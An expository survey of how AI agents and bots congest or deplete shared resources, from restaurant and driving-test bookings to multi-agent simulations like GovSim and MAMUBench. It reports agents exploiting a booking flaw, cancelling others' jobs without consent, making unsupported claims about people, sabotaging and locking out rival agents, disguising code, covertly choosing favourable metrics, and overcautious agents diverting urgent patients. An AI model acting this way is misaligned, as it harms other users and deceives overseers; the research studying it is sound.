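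Restaurants also have a problem with no-shows. Kwok's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* cites Resy figures from April to October 2024, in which bots and brokers had four times the no-show rate of ordinary users and twice the rate of cancellations within a day of the meal. Embarrassment may explain part of the gap, since a diner who cancels by telephone has to speak to someone. But brokers also hold tables for resale and sometimes can't sell them, so the figures don't show how a personal agent booking for one diner would behave. There is little evidence that is more direct. Barmann quotes Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, who says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors.

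Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, argued with an AI caller and told it never to ring again. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he found this unsatisfying because the caller didn't argue back. A regular customer would have worried about getting a table next time. Agents may also ignore rules that most people would respect. *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that an agent in Australia found a gym class full and exploited a flaw in the booking system to jump the queue.

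Small charges can partly replace the lost embarrassment. The bar in the BNN Bloomberg report had a $20 cancellation fee, but it couldn't collect from bots that gave invalid cards. The New York bar Double Chicken Please now charges $2.50 a person at booking, checks identification at the door and stops one guest from holding several reservations within a set period. Its co-founder Faye Chen told Kwok that fraudulent bookings have fallen, though she gave no figure. Because the bar uses all three measures, it is impossible to know which one worked.

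New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* describes, bans third parties from selling reservations without the restaurant's consent. It took effect in February 2025. Legislators were targeting resale, but a diner whose own agent books a table to eat at isn't reselling anything, and Jackson asks whether the law covers the new apps. Fishing rules fall behind in a similar way when boats gain catching power under limits written for weaker ones.

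Platforms have moved faster than legislators. Resy has banned unauthorised bots, but Anthropic's *Resy* advertises an official connection that lets the AI assistant Claude check availability and book tables. This kind of connection allows a platform to identify agents and limit their requests. Some restaurateurs prefer to avoid software altogether. Faisal reports that prime tables at Jeremy King's London restaurants are much easier to get by telephone.

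It is unclear how many people will use agents this way. Colville notes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) that every major AI company now offers one, but TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports almost no use at those three companies. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) links British restaurants' difficulties to the launch of Meta's Muse, but restaurants were complaining within days of the launch, too soon for Muse to have caused much of the trouble. Agents may be spreading first where bookings are hard to get.

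The most detailed figures are for Britain's driving tests, although the bots there work largely for resellers. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), traffic on the booking site increased fivefold between September 2024 and September 2025, and bots drove the increase. The share of slots still available fell from 15% to 5%. In one survey, about 31% of learners had used a third party to book, and some of them had paid up to £500 for a test that costs £62.

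Most of the increase in waits for driving tests has explanations other than bots. The pandemic prevented 1.1 million tests, the number of people passing the theory test rose by 43% in five years, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) had added only 83 examiners since 2021 when it needed about 400. The timing also fits poorly with bots as the main cause. The average wait was just over five weeks in February 2020 and had already reached 21 weeks by December 2024. Nine months later, after most of the surge in traffic, it was 22 weeks. This understates any effect of the bots, however, because learners can book only 24 weeks ahead and 70% of test centres had reached that limit.

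Resellers were drawn in by the shortage of test slots and then made it worse. Learners began booking tests before they were ready, or in places where they didn't intend to take them, so that they would have a slot to swap. The congestion lasts because a wasted slot leaves another learner in the queue for the following week.

The agency's booking system was almost 18 years old by then, and its replacement will arrive in stages between 2026 and 2030. Between January and September 2025 DVSA closed 880 business accounts for breaking its terms, but the auditors could not yet judge the effects. It also planned to let only learners book from spring 2026 and to allow them two changes per test. DVSA's *Driving test booking service consultation publishing the outcome and next steps* (2025) reports that 90% of the learners who responded already booked their own tests, so the first rule should inconvenience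 few of them. That rule may not stop a personal agent that uses the learner's own account, but the limit on changes applies whether the learner or the agent makes them. Carparison's *Backlogs and bots*, a car-leasing firm's blog post, reports that the queue was still growing after new rules came in.

The evidence for adding capacity is clearer. When DVSA sent qualified staff in other jobs back to examining, it carried out about 145,000 more tests than expected in six months, but this delayed other work in the agency. In 2024–25, about 130,000 of the 1.96 million tests that DVSA provided didn't take place for reasons outside its control. Agents might fill some of these slots by booking late cancellations that people would miss.

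### Charging at midnight

An electric car's charging timer is about as simple as a personal agent can be. It waits until electricity is cheap and then starts charging. This shifts demand away from the early evening, when people come home and cook, but if every supplier's cheap rate begins at midnight, all the cars on timers start charging at the same time.

Suppose 100 homes share one local transformer, and each has a car that needs three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If drivers plug in at evenly spaced times over six hours and charging starts immediately, up to about 50 cars charge together and draw 350 kilowatts. If timers start all 100 cars at midnight, the draw is 700 kilowatts. A coordinator that staggered the charging over eight hours could keep the draw to about 260 kilowatts. All three arrangements deliver the same energy. This is congestion, and here the software clearly causes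 the new peak, because the cars would not otherwise start at the same minute.

A 2022 *Nature Energy* study by Siobhan Powell and colleagues found that electric cars could raise peak net demand (the demand not met by wind and solar power) in the western United States by up to 25% under forecast adoption in 2035. Charging controls that responded to local conditions could strain the wider grid. Moving more charging to the daytime, when solar power is plentiful, reduced the strain even when charging times were not controlled.

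Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to delay scheduled starts by a random period of up to ten minutes. This prevents a sudden jump in demand, but cars that charge for three hours still overlap for most of that time. Lowering the peak requires start times hours apart, which suppliers can encourage by offering cheap rates at different times to different customers.

### Reviewers' attention

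Software can also use up the time of people who have to read its output. In 2019, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began offering cash for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that more than 15% of reports used to identify a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025.

Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. Even at the low end, finding one real flaw used to take about ten hours of reading, and at the 2025 rate it took thirty. A report with a 1% chance of winning $500 is worth $5 to its sender, which is too little to justify an afternoon's work but more than enough to justify a minute of prompting. The backlog clears when the reports stop, but volunteers who burn out may not come back, so prolonged congestion can deplete the supply of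 volunteers.

AI probably caused only part of the visible decline. Stenberg judged about a fifth of the 2025 reports to be AI-generated junk. Even if none of those was valid, removing them would raise the success rate only from 5% to about 6%. Either many AI-written reports went unrecognised, or the project was also receiving more weak reports for other reasons.

AI tools also helped the maintainers. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used them to examine curl's code and sent in findings that led to dozens of fixes. Reviewing his reports took up the volunteers' time too, but the fixes made it worthwhile. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the financial incentive for both unchecked guesses and careful work.

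## What AI agents do with a shared stock

Navigation apps and booking bots mostly cause congestion. Almost all the evidence on AI agents and depletion comes from simulations in which researchers give language models a shared, renewable stock and let each agent harvest for itself.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), the starting point for many later experiments. Five agents running on copies of the same language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, and all five fish at once. The agents then see each other's catches and can discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock has collapsed and fishing ends. A run lasts at most twelve months. The instructions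 explain the rules without encouraging cooperation or greed, and each agent's reward is its own catch.

When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 each, and the lake will be full again the next month. If each agent takes 12 instead, they remove 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. If each takes 12 again, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake. They have caught 160 tons in all, whereas taking 10 each for twelve months would have given them 600.

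A selfish agent has good reason to hold back if it expects the others to. If the other four take 10 tons each, it could take the remaining 60 in the first month and never fish again, but taking 10 tons a month for a year would bring it 120. Emptying the lake would bring it more only from the eighth month on, when holding back could yield at most another 50 tons, and only if the agent knew when the run would end. If it expects the others to empty the lake anyway, holding back would save nothing.

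Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 did badly at preserving the stock. Some, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used it all up in the first month of every run. GPT-4o did best. Across the fishery and two other settings with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a river, it kept the stock going for the full year in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4-turbo.

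Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. In separate tests, where each model chose a catch without group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that scored higher on these tests also kept the stock going longer, but better models do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that foresight made the difference. When the researchers prevented the four most successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. When agents could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the safe catch. Ostrom's laboratory participants similarly overharvested less once they could communicate.

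These results are now mainly of historical interest. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the advantage of larger models but found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose ones of similar size. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that some recent small models could sustain the resource, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is about a fifth the size of the Llama model that emptied the lake at once. It also found that prompts asking what would happen if everyone overfished worked mostly because they stated the safe limit as a number. That fits the view that the older models had trouble calculating the limit themselves.

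### Equal agents and unequal ones

Larger commercial models do well in a related game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents that couldn't communicate draw on a pool of $120, which doubled each round up to that limit. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and two smaller models kept the pool going for twelve rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in two of five runs.

Borah's game is easier than GovSim because the agents earn money from whatever they leave in the pool. Taking $3 adds $1 to an agent's score but reduces its share of the remainder by 75 cents, so the immediate gain is only 25 cents. In GovSim, a fish left in the lake earns nothing until somebody catches it. GPT-4o sustained GovSim's resources only about half the time, even with discussion, but never failed in Borah's game, so at least some of the apparent progress comes from the change of rules.

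The agents also did well only while they were equals. In another version, one agent, the king, chooses after seeing what the other three took and can take everything that is left. GPT-5 groups lost the pool in every run, after about four rounds on average. The o3 groups lost it in three runs out of five, and the GPT-4o groups never did. Cooperation among Hannesson's fishing countries similarly broke down when one of them could fish more cheaply than the rest.

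In the surviving runs that Borah describes in detail, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. A purely selfish king that planned ahead would do the same, since the agents know how many rounds remain and a full pool keeps yielding resources until the end. Kings that took too much early hurt themselves and everyone else.

A model can evidently answer a question about the future correctly and still not act on the answer, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these collapses. In separate tests, all six models could tell at least 92% of the time whether taking a lot or holding back would yield more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount in these tests, yet as king it took almost everything in the first round.

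Equal power doesn't protect a group either if one member has worse motives. In a similar simulation, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) found that one agent trained on documents portraying AI users as exploitative was enough to end all 15 runs early.

### A reserve that refills at different speeds

The fish in GovSim always double, so its results don't show how scarce a resource must be before agents overuse it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied this with a shared electricity reserve, changing only how fast it refilled.

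In their simulation, four copies of one model each play an electricity customer that also produces power. Each customer has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and would use 10 at night, but can do without 3 of them. Even if it stores all its surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short each night, or 11 kWh for the group. A shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, can cover this. Like the fish stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model, the reserve renews itself fastest when half full and not at all when empty, although customers can also add some of their surplus. If the reserve runs short, every customer gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. Heavy use also reduces the reserve's capacity.

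Each agent has instructions to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that draining the reserve will reduce future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but no request to cooperate. Each run lasts 24 days, but the agents don't know that. They can't communicate, see one another's draws, or set rules. In contrast, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies a GovSim commons where agents can make their own laws.

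Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure overuse by the reserve gap. This is how far the reserve is below half of its capacity at the end of each night, as a share of that half-capacity level, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half. The table compares the average gaps over ten runs with the gaps they calculated for self-interested users at two discount factors.

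| Fastest daily refill, with a group shortfall of 11 kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested users, factor 0.90 | Self-interested users, factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

Overuse begins when the group's shortfall exceeds the reserve's maximum refill rate. For each model, every run with a refill of 10 kWh had a larger gap than any run with 11 kWh. The agents therefore keep drawing what they need, which drains the reserve only when it can't refill fast enough to replace what they take.

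At the slowest refill rate, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, for the first time between day 14 and day 20 on average, depending on the model. Customers bought more than 93% of the electricity they had to get from the grid in the second half of the run. The reserve didn't recover because, once empty, it could grow only if customers contributed to it, and they didn't contribute enough.

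Very little restraint would have prevented this. With the reserve at half capacity, the group needed to do without about 1.8 kWh a night, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour per customer, and each could switch off six times that much. Once the reserve was empty, each customer was short 2.75 kWh every night.

### Self-interest or short-sightedness

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether selfishness explains the depletion by calculating what four self-interested users would do in the same simulation. Each user chooses a fixed policy for contributing, switching off demand and drawing from the reserve, to get the best service for itself over time. With a discount factor of 0.95 a day, these users keep the reserve at or above half of capacity in all four conditions, as does a planner who cares about the whole group. With a factor of 0.90, the self-interested users overuse the reserve in both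 scarce conditions. The AI groups' gaps match those of users with factors between about 0.90 and 0.92.

A user with a discount factor of 0.95 gives a benefit about two weeks away half the weight of one today. With a factor of 0.90, the weight halves in less than a week. Both users are equally selfish, but the reserve survives only with the more patient one, so the result suggests that the problem is short-sightedness rather than self-interest as such. The agents protected their own supply at night and so failed at their task of keeping that supply going for the whole run.

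The calculation may make patient self-interest look safer than it is. Each user in it chooses one policy and keeps to it, much as users do under the binding catch schedules that let Amir and Nannerup's self-interested users match a planner. In the fish war, where users can adjust their catch every period, even patient ones overfish. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their equilibrium would hold if users could respond to the state of the reserve each day.

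The agents may also have had a reason to act impatiently, because they didn't know how long the run would last. A 10% chance each day that it would end would justify a discount factor of 0.90. Poor planning, a weak understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

The agents also do not behave as if they had a stable discount factor. In an additional test, the reserve refilled quickly, but demand was higher and exceeded the fastest refill by 20%, the same margin as in the scarcest condition. The gaps rose to between 0.63 and 0.72, while self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of 0.19. The word "impatient" therefore describes how the reserve changed over time better than it describes anything inside the models.

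When the reserve refilled most slowly, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not significantly change the gap for the other two models. Gemini's reserve still fell below half of capacity, on average, at its lowest point.

The experiment had no human principals, so nobody complained about the grid bill or changed an agent's instructions. Two of the three models were small, inexpensive versions, and every group consisted of identical copies. The only prompt told agents to limit the demand they switched off, although switching off a little more was the easiest way to save the reserve. A prompt that asked for the lowest total cost over a month might have produced a different result.

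### When the resource starts afresh each round

Foresight matters less when the problem is congestion. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a case with no stock to deplete, where seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that has room for between one and six of them. An agent gains a point if it uses the resource when there is room or stays away when there isn't, and otherwise loses one.

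Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the simplest level, each agent flips a weighted coin. With two places for seven agents, for example, it tries to get in two-sevenths of the time. The more advanced groups use small language models that predict demand from recent rounds. Some of these groups combine different models, some also learn from their scores, and in the most advanced group, agents that behave alike can form factions.

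The coin-flippers cause the fewest overloads when there is room for fewer than about half of the agents. The two most advanced groups cause almost none when there is room for more than about 60%. Johnson also found the crossover at about one half with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson therefore recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations. With five stations, it would be worth paying for varied models that learn.

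The factions explain much of the crossover. Seven agents usually split into two opposing factions of three, with one agent left over. Three agents acting together overload a resource with two places but fit easily into one with four. Scarcity hardly affects the coin-flippers, whose expected overload rate is 32% of rounds with two places and 36% with five.

The comparison favours the coin-flippers because their coin reflects the capacity and the number of agents, which the language-model agents don't know. These agents' models are also tiny by current standards, and some are versions of GPT-2. Counting overloads also ignores unused places. When there is plenty of room, the agents in factions still use only three or four places on average, which prevents overloads but leaves capacity idle.

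Johnson also reports that individuals can do well while the system fails. When only one place was available, agents of one type won 84% of rounds even though the resource overloaded in about 92% of them. But an agent wins an overloaded round by staying away, so most of those wins would be worthless to a user who wanted to charge a car.

More capable models still overuse shared resources. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes a similar game played by groups of three or four commercial models that knew both the capacity and the group's size. Larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while flipping coins would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31%. Mori and Johnson caution that other conditions also varied between the larger and smaller models, so size may not be the cause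 of the difference.

Agents running on newer models can also crowd onto the same resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs a round, and the smaller one could process two. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all sixteen chose the larger server. The ten whose jobs it couldn't process all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to the larger one. After three rounds they had finished 14 jobs, although the servers could have finished all 16 in two rounds.

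Selfishness doesn't explain this either. In another test, nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 still had jobs to finish and learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. All nine chose it, so three got no place while the smaller server's two places stayed empty. Any one of them would have been certain of a place at the smaller server, compared with a two-in-three chance at the larger, so an agent that looked after its own job properly would have switched.

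Ezaki and colleagues found that five current models all left capacity unused after sharing such news. Agents that think alike need something to tell them apart, and with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number spread the requests out and got more jobs done, even though the agents weren't told what the number was for.

The same approach can help with a shared stock. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GovSim without communication. Agents prompted to predict what the others would do and respond to it gained a total of 207. Agents prompted to work out a division of the resource and take the part that matched their assigned role gained a total of 400. Identical agents can't gain much by predicting one another, but they are likely to arrive at the same division.

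### Agents with nobody to serve

In all these experiments the agents play for themselves. A personal agent acts for a user, who may be more or less patient than the model, may know the neighbours, and can change the instructions after a bad month. The experiments show what models do when they have a selfish goal and nobody corrects them.

Poor planning would probably carry over to agents that serve people. If a model doesn't adjust when tonight's draw will leave the reserve empty in two weeks, working for a user won't change that, and the user may not notice until the reserve is gone. Crowding would probably carry over too, since millions of people may use the same few models.

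Restraint is less certain to carry over to agents that each serve one user. The GPT-4o agents could agree to catch 10 tons each because nobody had told them to get more. A user can tell an agent to get more, and a model might bargain harder for someone else than for itself. But a user who expects to need the lake for years could ask for more restraint than the model would show unprompted.

None of these experiments varies whom an agent works for, so they can't separate the effect of loyalty to one user from the effects of weak planning or identical reasoning. To do that, researchers would have to keep the model and the resource the same and compare giving each user their own agent with having one agent serve all users.

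## One agent for each person against one agent for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues made that comparison in 77 scenarios. In each one, they gave the same users' requests either to a single agent that serves everyone (a coordinator) or to a team in which each user has their own agent. In 25 of the scenarios, researchers share an overnight token budget; in 24, patients share a clinic's calendar; in 25, groups of people share a food order or a booking; and in 3, programmers share the machines that test code before a release. All but those last 3 make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

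They ran most scenarios 20 times with each arrangement, using up to five models. The agents in a team could message one another in only some of the runs. None of the resources is a stock that grows back, so the results concern how agents divide limited capacity, not whether they would deplete a fishery.

The users had no common goal, but the scores mostly measure the group's result. An agent could therefore lower the score by serving its user well at the others' expense. The table gives averages for two Claude models, with messaging allowed in the teams.

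| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, share of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For the food orders and bookings, the score measures whether the group honours one user's particular request. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams.

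### A token budget and a release deadline

In one of the token-budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the night's budget is 100 million. Each researcher mentions deadlines and what would happen if a job were late, and the agents have to use this information to work out which jobs matter most. They can start, enlarge, shrink or cancel jobs, including other people's. The score is the value of the work finished by morning.

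Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the optimum with messaging and 7% without it. The poor results of larger teams correlated most strongly with using tokens on work that nobody finished. For example, some jobs have two stages, each worth 12 points once complete. Enough tokens for two stages earn 24 points if they all go to one such job, but nothing if they are split evenly among four, because each job then gets only half a stage.

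Other jobs create a conflict between the user's interests and the group's. These jobs have ten parts, each worth less than the one before, and the first three account for 63% of the total value. A user would like all ten parts done, but the group may gain more if each user stops after a few and leaves tokens for the most valuable parts of other users' jobs.

Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did, typically one or two agents per team. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not be the whole explanation. Loyalty can't explain the inactivity, because an agent that does nothing all night fails its own user.

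Interference with other people's jobs looks more like loyalty at others' expense. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with interference usually had higher group scores than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because cancelling one job frees tokens to finish another. A researcher whose job was cancelled would still have good reason to complain. Paliskara and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to judge whether users had consented and didn't check its judgments against people's.

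They also tried adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, while every user kept their own agent. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, even if the lead could only give advice. Teams of sixteen also improved, but not enough to beat the coordinator.

A similar problem arises in the code-release scenarios, where four users each want their agent to repair a faulty change and merge it into a shared program before a deadline, but there is only enough testing capacity for some of the changes. For any two changes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. In a random order, the more valuable change would go first half the time.

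Paliskara and colleagues easily fixed this by telling all the agents the release manager's priorities and having a lead announce that the last change on the list would not go in. The teams then reached 97% of the best possible value with both models, although there were only five runs of each scenario. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the priorities, and Sonnet 5 agents did when they were also told to drop the last change. Scores this high suggest that the agent whose user came last mostly gave way, which an agent loyal only to that user would have had no reason to do.

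### Urgent patients and group orders

In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic over a morning. To fit an urgent patient in before their deadline, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment and then find that person a new time. A case counts as a success only if both patients end up with an appointment. Each caller has their own agent, so a run involves between 17 and 52 agents.

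An agent loyal to an urgent patient would take a routine patient's slot at once, and might not rebook that person. Opus 5's agents were more often too reluctant to do this. Of the urgent patients who missed their deadline, they had booked well over half for a later day rather than move anyone. Sonnet 5's agents often booked nothing and suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department instead. These agents were too considerate or too cautious, which harmed their own patients.

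Paliskara and colleagues also varied how the information arrived. In half of the scenarios, the patient explains everything in one call. In the rest, the facts that make the case urgent arrive over two to five calls, some of them from relatives. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team was 4 percentage points behind the coordinator when the facts arrived in one call (92.8% against 96.8%), but 36 points behind when they were spread over several (56.9% against 92.6%). The coordinator has an advantage when the facts are spread out because it takes every call.

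Missing information mattered less for Opus 5. In 80% of the scattered cases that its teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run, but the patient still had no timely appointment. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often with messaging (69.5% of cases) than without it (81.0%). Agents without messaging could still read the shared calendar and patient notes.

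Three instructions removed most of the failures. Agents were told to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above both coordinators. The coordinators did not receive the new instructions, so the comparison slightly favors the separate agents. Even so, a clinic can get very good results when every patient has a separate agent.

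The last setting is a food order with a spending cap, or lodging whose cost the travellers must split. One user makes a specific request. A diner may want only a side dish, or a traveller may offer to pay extra to lower everyone else's bill. In nine scenarios the request concerns safety, as when someone has to eat early because of medication.

Most failures here began with unread messages. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the message was in that agent's context (the text a model can use when it acts) in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in their context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

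Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed cases succeeded for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. When the same cases were rerun without it, 46% and 30% succeeded, so the rule accounts for roughly 30 percentage points. Letting only one agent check out made almost no difference.

Unread messages leave much unexplained, since agents that could see the request still ignored it about a third of the time or more. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order against the user's request. In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, an agent made a claim about a person that was unsupported by anything it had seen. Opus 5 judged these claims, and there is no proof that they lowered the scores. Such claims would matter more among agents trying to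 share a fishery, where an agreement to limit fishing depends on agents believing each other's catch reports.

### Failures of coordination and conflicts of interest

One way to tell whether loyalty caused a failure is to ask if a perfectly loyal agent would have done the same thing. Such an agent would not have sat idle, left its messages unread, or sent an urgent patient to a waiting list. These are failures of coordination or competence, and fixing them would make most users better off. But a loyal agent might well have cancelled a rival's job or insisted on running the least valuable parts of its own user's work. These are conflicts of interest, in which one user gains less than the others lose.

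Most of the failures that Paliskara and colleagues could trace were coordination failures. Unlike a team, the coordinator serves everyone, but it also has every request in one context and nobody to negotiate with. The gap between 30% and 64% on the token budget therefore can't be attributed to loyalty alone.

A cleaner test is to keep one agent per user and change only the agents' goal. Abdullah X (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* with four agents that each requested part of 100 units of computing capacity for a task. Every agent could see what all four tasks needed and were worth. If the requests exceeded 100 units, each agent received capacity in proportion to its request. In some runs each agent's goal was its own user's payoff, and in others it was the total payoff for all users.

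With GPT-4.1 Mini and no limit on requests, the agents working for their own principals reached 99.7% efficiency, while the public-spirited agents reached only 82.5%. Some of the public-spirited agents reasoned that having a goal that covered everyone justified requesting enough capacity for everyone's work. Suppose four agents share 100 units in proportion to their requests, and each has a task that needs 25. If one requests 75 and the others request 25 each, it gets 50 units and they get about 17 each. It then has 25 units it can't use, and the other three are short by a total of 25.

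X found this in one of four models, after the main analysis, so it needs a dedicated test. The agents with a selfish goal may also have been more honest than selfish, because on average they didn't exaggerate their needs, even though an agent can gain by doing so under this rule when capacity is short. Still, the result shows that a collective goal isn't enough if agents misjudge their own part in reaching it. A limit of 30 units per agent, hidden from the agents, raised the public-spirited ones to 95.8%.

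### Agents with incompatible orders

Better communication can't satisfy both users when they want opposite things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others. The experiment included 120 four-hour runs for each model.

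All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised code to look like another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked out the rest and then relented. In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflicting orders and asked for a human to step in.

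The agents had the same kind of orders whichever model they ran on, so loyalty to one user doesn't by itself lead to sabotage. Much depends on whether the model infers that the other agents are also following orders, and on what it will do to carry out its own. Anthropic observes that more capable models can also use force more quickly, so greater capability doesn't guarantee restraint.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the software. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. This settled the dispute peacefully, but no user had agreed to the contest or its rules. Agents negotiating fishery quotas could likewise bind their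 users to terms that favoured whoever had the shrewdest agent.

A second experiment by Anthropic is closer to the booking bots that check for a table hundreds of times an hour. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Unlike in most of the clinic failures, an agent here could help its own user by doing what was clogging the system for everyone.

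### People who send a delegate

In all these experiments, the users exist only as text in a prompt. Real people choose what to ask of an agent, and they may choose differently when they won't make each decision themselves. In earlier studies, people who delegated to other people tended to pick someone who would be selfish on their behalf, partly because it shifted the blame.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found more cooperation when people delegated to simple software. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left. Paying in a unit is rather like leaving a fish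 in the water to keep the stock from collapsing.

If all six pay 2 each round, they reach the target and keep 20 each. If one player pays nothing and the other five make up the difference, that player keeps 40 and the others keep 16 each. If nobody pays, each keeps 4 on average. Players are tempted to let others pay, but this is risky because a group that falls just short will probably lose everything.

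Some groups played for themselves. In others, each player chose one of five ready-made agents at the start and then watched. One agent always paid nothing, one always paid 2 and one always paid 4. The other two responded to what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round, one by making up for low payments and the other by matching high ones. The agents were labelled with letters instead of names, so players saw nothing that marked an agent as generous or greedy. In another version, players set up their own agent by choosing its opening payment and how it would respond to others.

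| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people set up themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The numbers are small: four of the 12 groups made up only of people failed, compared with three of the 23 made up only of delegates. If delegation made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. The people-only groups also came from an earlier experiment. Players' choices of agent offer some further support, however, because they picked the non-paying agent less often, and the generous and reciprocating agents more often, than a model based on people's own play had predicted.

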